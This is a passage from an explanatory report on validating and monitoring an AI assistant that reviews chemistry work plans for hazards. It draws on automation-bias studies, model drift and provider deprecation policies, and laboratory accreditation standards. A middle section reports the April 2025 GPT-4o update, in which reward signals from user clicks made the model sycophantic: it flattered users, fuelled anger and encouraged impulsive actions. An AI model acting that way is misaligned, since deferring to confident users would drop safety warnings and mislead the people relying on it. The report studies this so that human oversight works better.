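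Citations seem to have made the wrong advice more persuasive. Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the assistant's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so physicians who were already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously. Still, an assistant for chemists will probably cite safety data sheets, and a department shouldn't assume that the citations will help people catch the assistant's errors.

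Experience only partly protects people from an assistant's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists got 82.3% of the mammograms right when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

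A department also cannot rely on an assistant's explanations to protect users from its bad advice. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

### Whether a human check can make up for weak validation

A department might argue that its assistant needs little testing because two people read every plan anyway. This argument has some official support in draft Annex 22, the European proposal on AI in drug manufacturing, which contemplates reduced testing of a model when a person reviews its output but calls for records of the review. The argument is also sound in principle, since an error does no harm if somebody catches it.

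The argument depends on a number that departments rarely know:

share of plans with an uncaught critical error = share where the assistant makes one × share of those that the reviewers miss.

If the assistant makes a critical error in 5% of plans and reviewers miss 10% of those errors, 0.5% of plans go ahead with a critical error. If reviewers miss 65%, as physicians did in a study by Chanda and colleagues when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, 3.3% of plans do. The assistant's error rate is uncertain if validation is weak, and so is the miss rate if nobody has tested how well reviewers catch errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns in a brief on AI and diagnosis that the assumption of reliable human review doesn't always hold.

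A safety officer reviewing an assistant's advice can object to a wrong instruction, such as putting water on a hydride fire, but has to think of a missing disposal step unprompted. Omissions are probably the more common problem, since they made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice. Experiments on automation bias mostly tested wrong answers, so they may overstate how well people would catch omissions.

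*From model failure to system harm* points out that, besides knowledge, the reviewer needs enough attention to use it, the authority to stop the work and a real opportunity to do so. A safety officer who gets a plan ten minutes before the experiment may have the knowledge and the authority but not enough time to review it.

Two signatures help less than they seem to if the chemist and the officer work from the same list. If each independently missed 30% of errors, only 9% would be missed by both. With a shared list, they will tend to miss the same things, and the share missed by both could be close to 30%. The officer could write down the main hazards before opening the assistant's list, which would leave a record of what the officer noticed without help. Whether this would reduce automation bias is uncertain, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still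 gave up many right answers.

### Measuring the check with planted errors

Waiting for the assistant's own mistakes is a slow way to test reviewers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial with pathologists in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. The pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to their detriment in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of all readings and 10% of those in which the model was wrong. Only the 10% figure measures how well they checked the model. A department that reviews 200 plans a year with an equally accurate assistant would see four or five errors a year to learn from.

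A department can measure how well reviewers catch an assistant's errors by planting some. It could take 60 old plans with known hazards and have the assistant list the hazards and recommend precautions for each. Somebody who won't take part in the review would then alter 30 of the lists, deleting an important hazard from some and adding a dangerous recommendation to others. Chemists and safety officers would review the plans as usual, without knowing which lists are faulty. The main result is the share of planted errors they catch, counted separately for deleted hazards and dangerous recommendations. The department should also record how often they reject good advice, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error but be of little use.

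Some reviewers should get the same plans without a list. If they notice a missing disposal step 80% of the time, but reviewers whose list doesn't mention it notice it only 60% of the time, the list has made the review worse on that point, even though it may improve the average plan.

A test with 30 planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share reviewers catch. If they catch 27, the rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 97%. The interval should be wider still if only two safety officers did all the reviewing, since the result then depends heavily on those two people. The test could still quickly reveal that review is unreliable, for example if a department expected its reviewers to catch nearly everything and they caught only 15.

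Trial conditions need to resemble ordinary work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found that experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but that their errors were larger when they had to hurry. Reviewers who have plenty of time may therefore do better in a trial than they would at work. They will probably also be more alert when half of the lists are faulty than when one in 44 is, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

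A department could get closer to the real rate by occasionally planting an error in a live review. Staff should know that this happens, but not when. Whoever plants the error has to hold the plan back until the error is corrected, because it could otherwise cause an accident.

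## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when the provider changes the model

A department's test results may no longer hold once the provider changes the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then reversed the update within days because the new version agreed with people too readily. The company had tested the update in several ways before release, and later explained why the tests had missed the problem.

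### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts.

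Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model tailoring its answers to look good to the people who judge them without making the answers better. The new GPT-4o flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. An assistant with this fault might drop a warning when reviewing a chemist's plan because the chemist sounds confident.

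OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight. The second account described the training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals (for correctness, safety, whether users like them and so on), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how OpenAI used memory and fresher data.

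Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

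### Good results on the wrong questions

Before the release, OpenAI ran benchmarks, which it calls offline evaluations, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Separate safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users.

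None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behavior felt slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good quantitative results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

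In the terms used for the laboratory balance, the update passed verification but was not valid for its use, because the list of requirements was incomplete. A bigger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, which was the wrong thing to measure. A department that judges an assistant by staff ratings could make the same mistake, since chemists may well prefer an assistant that approves their plans quickly to one that raises awkward objections.

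OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavior problems block a release even when its metrics look good, and to announce subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. These changes are sensible, but the next unmeasured problem will probably be something other than sycophancy, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything.

The episode is one more reason to test the whole assistant, because parts that pass separately may fail together. A department should also let a safety officer hold back a new version if its lists seem odd, at least until someone has read a batch of them.

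Sycophancy is easy to test for. A tester could submit 20 old plans, each with a known omission, once as written and once with an added sentence saying that the group has run this reaction for years without trouble. If warnings disappear more often with the added sentence than when the same plan is resubmitted unchanged, the assistant is deferring to the chemist.

A department that reviews 200 plans a year would have reviewed about three between the release and the end of the rollback, too few for anyone to notice a pattern. The experiments in those plans might also have been over before the old version returned.

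An assistant built on a pinned version of GPT-4o should not have been affected. The update was to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the dated versions that OpenAI offers to developers are all from 2024.

### What earlier studies of drift measured

Researchers had already documented such changes, often called drift. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates in March and October 2026 for the two GPT-4 versions, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison.

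The most famous result concerned prime numbers. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They argued that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed. A little additional training can change a model's behavior considerably while leaving its underlying abilities much the same.

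Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June figure fits the objection, because the model answered "composite" about 99% of the time, which would score about 50% on this test regardless of ability. The March figure fits it less well, because if the model again recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right. But about four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors. The March version probably recognized the easy composites and guessed at the rest.

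The June version had also stopped working through the problem. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. A different prompt might have restored the old performance. That possibility matters to whoever has to repair the assistant, but it doesn't protect a chemist who doesn't get a warning. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* makes much the same point about products built on these models.

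The results on computer code show that a better model can break a product that uses it. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers worked, compared with 52% in March. An assistant for chemists could fail the same way if its software extracts the hazards from the model's answer and a new version of the model formats them differently.

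The result on medical exam questions is probably the most useful one for a department. GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some changed from wrong to right, so the drop in the score understates how many went from right to wrong. Based on these figures, that number is between about 4% and 8% of all the questions. A department that compares two versions should therefore run the same cases on both and read every case where the result changed.

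Some answers will change by chance. When Chen and colleagues ran each of two versions of GPT-3.5 twice on opinion questions, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. A department should first run the old version twice to learn how much variation is normal.

### How the assistant in use can differ from the one tested

The simplest cause is an alias, a name that the provider points at whichever version it currently prefers. Google moved the alias "gemini-flash-latest" in January 2026 and again in May. A company whose assistant used this alias would have changed its customers' model twice without editing anything. Aliases can also be hard to recognize. Google Cloud lists "gemini-2.5-pro" both as an alias that updates automatically and as the version it points to.

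Specifying a model version by name may not be enough to prevent the provider from replacing it. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later, on October 8, began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on October 13, and on December 1 announced that requests for it would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notices.

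The replacement may well be better, but the department hasn't tested it, and the chemist's screen may not show that a different model wrote the list. An error message would be safer, because the assistant would stop working and somebody would ask why. Anthropic's retired models return an error, and retired models on Google Cloud typically do too. The same company can therefore handle retirement differently in two of its services, so a department needs to know which one its assistant uses.

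Providers also reroute individual requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Safeguards against misuse may react to toxic or explosive materials, so a weaker model could end up handling the most dangerous plans, where the department most needs the assistant's help. Test cases about everyday solvents wouldn't reveal this, so the department should also test its most alarming legitimate plans and ask the maker to log which model answered each one.

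Instructions and settings can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's first repair in April 2025 changed the system prompt, before the company restored the old version of the model. Makers of assistants can change their own instructions at any time, and a provider can also force them to move those instructions. OpenAI scheduled its stored, reusable prompts for shutdown on November 30, 2026, so developers had to move the text into their own software. Someone should check that the move didn't alter the text.

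Another setting, temperature, controls how random an answer is. Testers often set it near zero to make results more repeatable, as Chen and colleagues did. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the latest version of its developer interface, and Google deprecated it in July 2026. With newer models, a department will have to submit each test case several times and count how often a critical error appears.

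A model can also become unavailable suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A department should decide in advance what to do during such a gap. Returning to human-only review is safe if the reviewers still have the time and practice to do it. Letting the provider substitute another model means using an assistant that nobody in the department has tested.

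It can be hard for customers to tell whether a provider has changed a model. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a customer who had used the same settings since April reported less consistent results and asked Google whether it had replaced the model without changing its name. The post doesn't establish that Google did, but it shows that even a customer who keeps careful records may have to ask the provider.

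### What providers now promise

The main providers let developers choose a particular model version, but keep it available only for a limited time. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number it offers. It has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models, but this doesn't help a laboratory whose assistant needs to send requests to a retired model.

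| | Stated minimum notice | Recent case | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | None in its release notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro: November 2 to December 1, 2026 | Often go to a newer model |

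OpenAI makes the most generous promise, at least six months' notice for generally available models, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns. It doesn't appear to have kept this promise for GPT-4o. On October 14, 2026, it announced that the remaining 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with GPT-4.1, would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. The deprecation page lists no reason.

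An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* policy gave at least six months' notice before retiring most models. The current version gives 60 days, but it also lists a date for each active model before which Anthropic doesn't expect to retire it, usually a year after launch. For Claude Fable 5, that date is June 9, 2027. These dates are tentative, and they don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude service that Google manages, which set their own schedules.

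Google's notices can go out of date quickly. On September 18, 2026, Google said the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. About six weeks later, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A department gets less stability from using a chatbot directly than from using an assistant that calls a pinned model version. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, as it had announced, but developers can use the version dated November 2025 until April 1, 2027.

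All of these policies are about retirement. None commits the provider to giving notice when it adjusts the filters around a version that remains available, so pinning removes only some of the risk. Running a model with downloadable weights on the laboratory's own computers would remove more of it, but the laboratory would have to maintain the system and might have to use a weaker model. OpenAI also says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

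### Keeping the evidence current

Sixty days is a short time to validate a successor. The department would have to rerun its test cases, repeat the trial with planted errors and read the failures. One safety officer's summer leave could use up a third of the period. It makes more sense to start when the provider releases a likely successor than to wait for the retirement notice. Shadow deployment suits this well. The new version reviews the same plans as the old one, and the department compares the two sets of lists before any chemist sees the new ones.

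Between versions, a small set of fixed cases can serve the same purpose as the balance's check weight. Suppose a department runs 30 plans with known critical hazards every morning. If an overnight change makes the assistant fail one in ten plans like these, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) that at least one of the 30 will fail that day. If any plan fails, the assistant should stay off until someone has found out why. This check would have missed the sycophancy of April 2025 unless some of the plans came from confident chemists, so a safety officer should also read a few complete lists each month without looking for a particular fault.

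Before buying an assistant, the department should ask the seller in writing to name the exact model version, pass on the model provider's notices, announce its own changes to instructions and documents, and let requests fail when the chosen version is unavailable. The US Food and Drug Administration has begun asking similar questions about updates by third parties. The assistant should also store the model version and instructions used with every list. If a fault later comes to light, the department can find the plans it affected and review them again before anyone repeats the work.

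## ISO/IEC 17025: how accredited testing laboratories validate methods and software

Testing laboratories have long had to decide what to do when methods, instruments or software change. They usually follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2017. According to its abstract, the standard sets general requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories (ISO/IEC, 2017). A laboratory that measures pesticides in food, for example, can ask a national accreditation body to assess it against the standard.

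Accreditation covers the validity of a laboratory's results, not whether the laboratory is a safe place to work. A technician who evaporates ether beside a hot plate can still produce a valid result. Clause 8.5.3 requires a laboratory's response to a risk to be proportional to the possible impact on the validity of its results, not to the possible injuries. The nine risks listed in *Guidelines for the management of digitalised systems in laboratories* (Salingros, 2024), from cyberattacks to the end of a service, likewise matter for the accuracy of test results or for information security.

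A chemistry department that applies these rules to its assistant is therefore doing so by analogy. The same reasoning about evidence applies, but the department has to consider plans that could hurt someone rather than the wrong results the standard covers.

### Which methods need validation

IAS's *Assessment Checklist for 17025* (2025), a form for an accreditation body's assessors, reproduces the standard's requirements clause by clause. How much a laboratory has to do depends on where its method comes from.

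A laboratory that measures chloride in drinking water by a published standard method, for example, only has to verify that it can achieve the required performance and keep the records, because others have already established how well the method performs. The laboratory must validate any non-standard method, any method it developed itself, and any standard method it has modified or uses outside the method's intended scope.

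Suppose a laboratory uses a standard method for measuring salt in water to test a customer's salted peanuts. EA, the association of European accreditation bodies, discusses a nearly identical case in its published answers to questions about ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory has to call this an in-house method based on the water standard. It also has to validate the method, because the original validation took place in very different circumstances. For example, fat in the nuts might hold back some of the salt, which no test on water would have revealed.

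An AI review of chemists' work plans is more like the peanuts than the water. EA reserves the term "standard method" for documents that a recognized body has approved by consensus, and expects them to be public and to indicate how well the method performs. A product manual doesn't meet that definition, and neither does a benchmark score. The department would have to treat its review as a method of its own and validate it. (Medical laboratories have a lighter route for products that somebody else has validated.)

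### How much validation is enough

The standard requires validation to be "as extensive as is necessary" for the application. It sets no sample size or pass mark, because how much validation is enough depends on what the customer needs. If a customer wants to check that peanuts labelled as 1% salt contain roughly that much, the laboratory might validate its method by adding known amounts of salt to unsalted nuts and comparing the measured amounts with the amounts added. Validating a method for detecting traces of salt in a salt-free product would require many more tests, most of them at very low concentrations.

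By the same reasoning, how much validation an AI assistant needs depends on its use. If it only looks up flash points and links to the safety data sheets, the department might check a few dozen answers against those sheets. An assistant that reviews plans needs much more validation, because no reference document lists what a plan has left out.

The standard also suggests six techniques for validating a method, which a laboratory can combine. Each has a rough counterpart in validating the assistant.

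| Technique for a test method | Counterpart for plan review |
|---|---|
| Measure reference materials | Submit old plans whose hazards experts have agreed on |
| Assess the factors that influence the result | Remove the reference documents or instructions and see what changes |
| Vary conditions such as temperature | Abbreviate a reagent's name, change the units or reorder the steps |
| Compare with another validated method | Compare with a careful review by people without AI |
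| Compare results between laboratories | Have another department test the same assistant on the same plans |
| Evaluate measurement uncertainty | Submit each plan several times and put an interval around the catch rate |

The comparison with people is the weakest of these because it requires departments to first measure how good their own reviews are, and few have done so.

A laboratory must keep five records of a validation: the procedure, the requirements, the performance it measured, the results, and a statement that the method is valid, detailing its fitness for the intended use. The statement is the most useful to copy because somebody has to write down the limits. The department's statement might read: "This version of the assistant, with the January document set, is fit for listing omitted hazards in plans that use up to 50 grams of a flammable or water-reactive solid, provided that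 a chemist and a safety officer also review the plan. We have not tested it on toxic gases." A chemist who uploads a plan for phosgene, a toxic gas, can then see that the validation doesn't cover it.

The weakness of "as extensive as is necessary" is that the laboratory decides what is necessary. In an accredited laboratory, an outside assessor at least reads the records. EA advises assessors not to judge how a laboratory assesses its risks, but to object if there is proof that a missed or badly assessed risk affects the results. An ordinary chemistry department has no such assessor, and the person who wrote the test may also want the assistant. NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Software Quality Assurance* (2019), a procedure from the US measurement institute, warns that self-validation is extremely difficult and suggests that smaller laboratories evaluate one another's files. Two departments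 could do this in a few afternoons.

### When a change requires new validation

When a laboratory changes a validated method, it must determine the effect of the change. If the change affects the original validation, the laboratory must validate the method again. The 2017 edition made this a requirement. It was only in a note in the 2005 edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018), a comparison of the two editions by NATA, the Australian accreditation body.

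The rule depends on someone being able to work out what a change does before repeating the tests. That is often possible, as when the balance moves to another fume hood, but not with a new version of a foundation model. The provider's release notes may mention better coding or lower cost, but a safety officer can't learn from them whether the model still asks how the chemist will destroy leftover hydride. The department therefore has to run some tests to find out whether it needs to revalidate the model.

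It seems safest to assume that a new model version affects the original validation, because Chen and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 versions showed that many answers can change while the score barely changes. After a smaller change, such as a correction to one safety data sheet, the department could rerun the plans that involve that chemical and do no further testing if the lists stay the same apart from ordinary variation.

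### Software and the off-the-shelf note

Clause 7.11.2 covers the systems a laboratory uses to collect, process, record, report, store or retrieve data. Before introducing these systems, the laboratory must validate that they function properly, including the interfaces between their parts. It must also authorize, document and validate any change before implementing it.

The clause requires laboratories to authorize and test software changes before using them. If an AI assistant calls its model through an alias, a new model can reach the laboratory before anyone there has done either. Such an assistant can't satisfy the clause, however good the new model is. An assistant pinned to a specific model version comes much closer to satisfying it.

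Under clause 7.11.4, a laboratory that uses an outside provider must still ensure that whoever runs the system complies with the applicable requirements. EA accepts a contract as evidence if the laboratory set its selection criteria first and is competent to judge whether the provider meets them. EA also suggests visiting the provider, which is realistic for a local software firm but hardly for a company that serves a foundation model worldwide. It still expects the laboratory to validate the software's functions itself. For the department, this means getting what assurances it can in the contract and testing whatever the contract doesn't cover, including the functions it will use.

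A note to clause 7.11.2 appears to exempt some software from further validation. Under the note, a laboratory can consider commercial off-the-shelf software sufficiently validated when it is "in general use within its designed application range". *Software Validation Relative to EMC Lab Assessments* (In Compliance Magazine) reproduces an older wording, which gave word processing, database and statistical programs as examples.

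The note makes sense for a statistics program, where another check by the laboratory would add little. The program's maker has specified what the standard deviation function should return, every answer is either right or wrong, and so many people use the function that somebody would probably have noticed a fault.

A general language model is commercial and in general use, but it's much less clear that it has a designed application range. The provider built the model to answer questions on almost any subject, including chemistry, and if that counts as its range, almost nothing would fall outside it and the condition in the note would be meaningless. A range helps a laboratory only if the maker has specified how the software should perform within it. A provider may publish benchmark scores, but these are not a specification of how often the model should notice a missing disposal step.

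Widespread use is also weaker evidence for a language model than for a statistics program. When millions of people ask a model to improve their emails, they are not testing its answers about hydride fires. People who do ask about hydrides may never learn that the answer left something out.

A product sold specifically for reviewing chemical work plans fits the note better, because its maker can state a range of use. The department would still have to check that its own work falls within that range. In July 2026, A2LA, a US accreditation body, gave an example of what can go wrong. Two standards for testing how a plastic stretches require different measures of stiffness. ASTM D638 calls for a secant modulus, the slope of a line from the start of the stress-strain curve to a point on it, and ISO 527 calls for a chord modulus, the slope between two points on the curve. If a laboratory tests to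 ISO 527 with software that calculates the secant modulus, it hasn't followed the method, even though the software works as its maker intended.

The note also covers less than its wording suggests. Adding instructions and reference documents to a model is configuration, and the clause itself requires laboratories to validate configuration changes. NIST accepts commercial packages as validated but treats configuring them as software engineering that the laboratory must verify and validate. It also tells laboratories to check spreadsheets, because rounding or taking a small difference between large numbers can make a result inaccurate. EA adds that notes cannot overrule a requirement and that ISO's drafting rules don't allow notes to contain permissions.

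A department could reasonably rely on the note for the program that opens the chemist's PDF, but shouldn't rely on it for the list of hazards.

### Flexible scope: approval of the procedure for making changes

Accreditation covers a listed scope of work. With a fixed scope, the accreditation body evaluates each new or modified activity before the laboratory can offer it under accreditation. A laboratory may miss a customer's deadline while it waits for this evaluation.

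The alternative is a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within stated bounds without a fresh evaluation each time, because the accreditation body has already assessed how the laboratory develops and validates them. European accreditation bodies don't have to offer flexible scopes, but those that do must follow the rules in EA (2023).

Suppose a laboratory has a flexible scope for measuring metals in water by one technique, and a customer asks about a metal it has never measured. The laboratory first checks that the request falls within the bounds of its scope, and tells the customer that it can't issue an accredited report yet. It then develops the method, validates it, has an authorized person approve it, and adds it to a list that outsiders can normally ask to see. After that, it can report the result under accreditation. If the validation fails, the laboratory has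 to find out why and correct the problem, which may mean narrowing the bounds. The accreditation body later examines a sample of such changes, and can reduce or withdraw the flexibility if the laboratory has managed them badly.

The limits of a flexible scope depend on the laboratory's proven competence. ILAC (2010), then the international association of accreditation bodies, excluded changes that introduce a new measurement principle. INAB's *Flexible scope of accreditation for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* similarly requires laboratories in Ireland to use a technique that the accreditation body has already assessed.

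This arrangement would suit an assistant whose model changes every few months. The department's safety committee could approve the validation procedure once, then let the safety officer adopt any new model version that passes it. The bounds might be the same intended use, the same classes of material and no larger quantities. Reading photographs of the apparatus or controlling a heater would fall outside them and go back to the committee. (US regulators allow something similar for medical devices, with change plans that they approve in advance.)

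A chemist who adapts a method for a new metal understands the technique and can predict most of what might go wrong. The analogy is weak here because nobody in the department understands the inside of a foundation model that well, or can say whether a new version amounts to a new "principle". The bounds therefore have to describe the use, and the tests have to uncover the kinds of problems a chemist could have predicted, which would take more than a few spot checks.

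EA's conditions for granting flexibility also suggest caution. An accreditation body has to consider how stable the laboratory's technical staff is and how well the body itself knows the activity, since the competence needed in a new field may not be fully known. It should also look at real examples of changes the laboratory has managed. A safety committee could similarly supervise one complete model change before letting the safety officer handle the next one alone. If that officer leaves, the committee should withdraw the permission until the successor has completed a supervised change.

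### What the accreditation bodies advise about AI

Two bulletins apply the existing rules to AI. UKAS, the British accreditation body, published *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* in June 2025. In March 2026, UKAS and its German counterpart, DAkkS, published a second bulletin with the same title. Both cover laboratories and other organizations that test, inspect or certify things. Neither adds requirements, and the standards remain authoritative.

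The 2025 bulletin follows ISO/IEC 17025 closely, often replacing "shall" with "should". Clause 4.2.2 calls for validating an AI system and its interfaces before introducing it, and for authorizing and validating changes before implementing them. Clause 5.1.6 repeats the rule of validating again after a change that affects the original validation. UKAS did not carry over the off-the-shelf note. The note still applies, but the bulletin gives laboratories no support for skipping validation.

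Under clause 5.1.3, an organization should take an AI system out of service if it gives questionable results, and keep it out until somebody has corrected it and verified that it works. The organization should also examine the effect on earlier work. For example, if the assistant recommended a water extinguisher for a hydride fire, the department would switch it off, reread the plans it had reviewed since it last passed a check, and warn the chemists concerned. At 200 plans a year, the department might have to reread about 17 plans if it checked the assistant monthly, but usually one or none if it checked daily, unless the check cases had been missing the fault all along.

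To monitor a system under clause 5.2, an organization should record data on its outputs so that trends are detectable, and act when results fall outside criteria it set beforehand. It should check more often when the system plays a larger part in the outcome. Each week, the department could plot the share of known hazards the assistant finds in a fixed set of plans. The chart would show a slow fall from 96% to 90% that users could miss in daily work.

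Accredited organizations must already report significant changes to their accreditation body, and in the 2026 bulletin DAkkS counts adopting AI as one. The notification should describe what the system does, what type of AI it uses, what data or knowledge went into its training, where in the process the organization uses it and how far the organization relies on it. A laboratory that buys an assistant may be unable to say much about the training data, because the maker may not know either. A department without accreditation has no accreditation body to notify, but it could send the same description to its safety committee before first using the system.

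UKAS and DAkkS distinguish three degrees of reliance: purely administrative support, advice that supports a decision, and any attempt to delegate the decision itself. The more an organization relies on a system for critical steps, the stronger its validation and human oversight must be. Translating routine emails counts as administrative support, but translating a technical document for use in an assessment does not, because a mistranslation could change the outcome. If AI advice affects an essential step, the organization needs a process to deal with automation bias.

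Under current accreditation frameworks, people must make the final decisions on conformity, meaning whether the thing under assessment meets its requirements. If a standard assigns a decision to a competent person, an organization can't give it to an algorithm, regardless of the algorithm's performance or technical specifications.

The plan-review assistant's mistakes could burn someone, but these categories, taken literally, would seem to put it in the lowest-risk group with the email translator, because it has no influence on whether a test result or a product conforms to requirements. The department has to replace "decision on conformity" with "decision to let the work begin". The assistant then counts as advisory, and nobody may delegate the decision that the chemist and the safety officer make when they sign.

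Neither bulletin includes a worked validation with numbers. UKAS intends to add case studies to the joint bulletin over the coming year, according to *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment*, and these may help.

A ban on delegating decisions to the assistant is hard to enforce, because a safety officer who signs every plan the assistant has passed is in effect letting it decide. ISO/IEC 17025's methods for monitoring results include blind samples, which staff test without knowing the expected answer. A laboratory can test plan review in the same way, by planting errors in the assistant's lists. The share that reviewers catch is a fair measure of how much of the decision is still theirs.

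## CLIA and ISO 15189: how medical laboratories check a product others have validated

Most tests in a hospital laboratory come from a manufacturer that has already validated them, and repeating that work in every hospital would be wasteful. US law divides the work between the manufacturer and the laboratory. The regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) cover laboratories that test human specimens for medical purposes. The amount of evidence such a laboratory needs depends mainly on whether it uses the test as sold.

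### Checking the maker's figures or producing new ones

The central rule is 42 CFR 493.1253, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*. Suppose a hospital buys a blood glucose test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved, and uses it unmodified. Before reporting patient results, the laboratory must show that its accuracy (closeness to the true value), precision (agreement between repeated measurements) and reportable range (the span of values it can report) are comparable to the manufacturer's. It must also verify that the manufacturer's reference interval, the range of normal values, suits its own patients. Some simple tests, known as waived tests, are exempt.

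The laboratory must establish the performance figures itself if it modifies the test, develops its own, follows a textbook procedure or buys a test whose maker provides none. It must then also establish analytical sensitivity (how small an amount the test can detect), analytical specificity (including which other substances interfere) and any other property the test depends on. The rule sets no minimum number of samples, whether the laboratory is verifying the maker's figures or establishing its own.

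### A comparison on five blood samples

A laboratory replacing its glucose analyzer might first decide that the old and new machines' results must agree within 8% for every sample, then run the same five blood samples on both. Laboratories usually use more samples, but five are enough to show the reasoning.

| Old analyzer (mg/dL) | New analyzer (mg/dL) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | +4.0% |
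| 90 | 93 | +3.3% |
| 140 | 143 | +2.1% |
| 220 | 225 | +2.3% |
| 400 | 352 | −12.0% |

The average difference is less than 0.1%, which looks excellent, but only because four small errors in one direction cancel a large one in the other. The new analyzer fails at 400. Until somebody finds the cause, the laboratory could report results only up to 220, the highest value that passed, and dilute stronger samples to bring them into that range. (All of this assumes that the old analyzer is right, which the laboratory could check with samples of certified concentration.)

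To check precision, the laboratory might measure one sample 20 times. If the readings average 100 with a standard deviation of 2, the spread is 2%, which is below a maker's figure of, say, 2.5%. Twenty readings give only a rough estimate, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.5 to 2.9.

An assistant's average catch rate can hide the same kind of failure. The assistant might catch nearly every omission in small-scale plans but miss half of those in scaled-up plans, and the average would still look good if most of the test plans were small-scale.

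### The same properties in plan review

Accuracy and precision carry over fairly well to an AI assistant. The department can test accuracy on old plans with agreed hazards, and precision by submitting the same plan repeatedly. It needs two accuracy figures, the share of known hazards the assistant finds and the share of its warnings that are useful.

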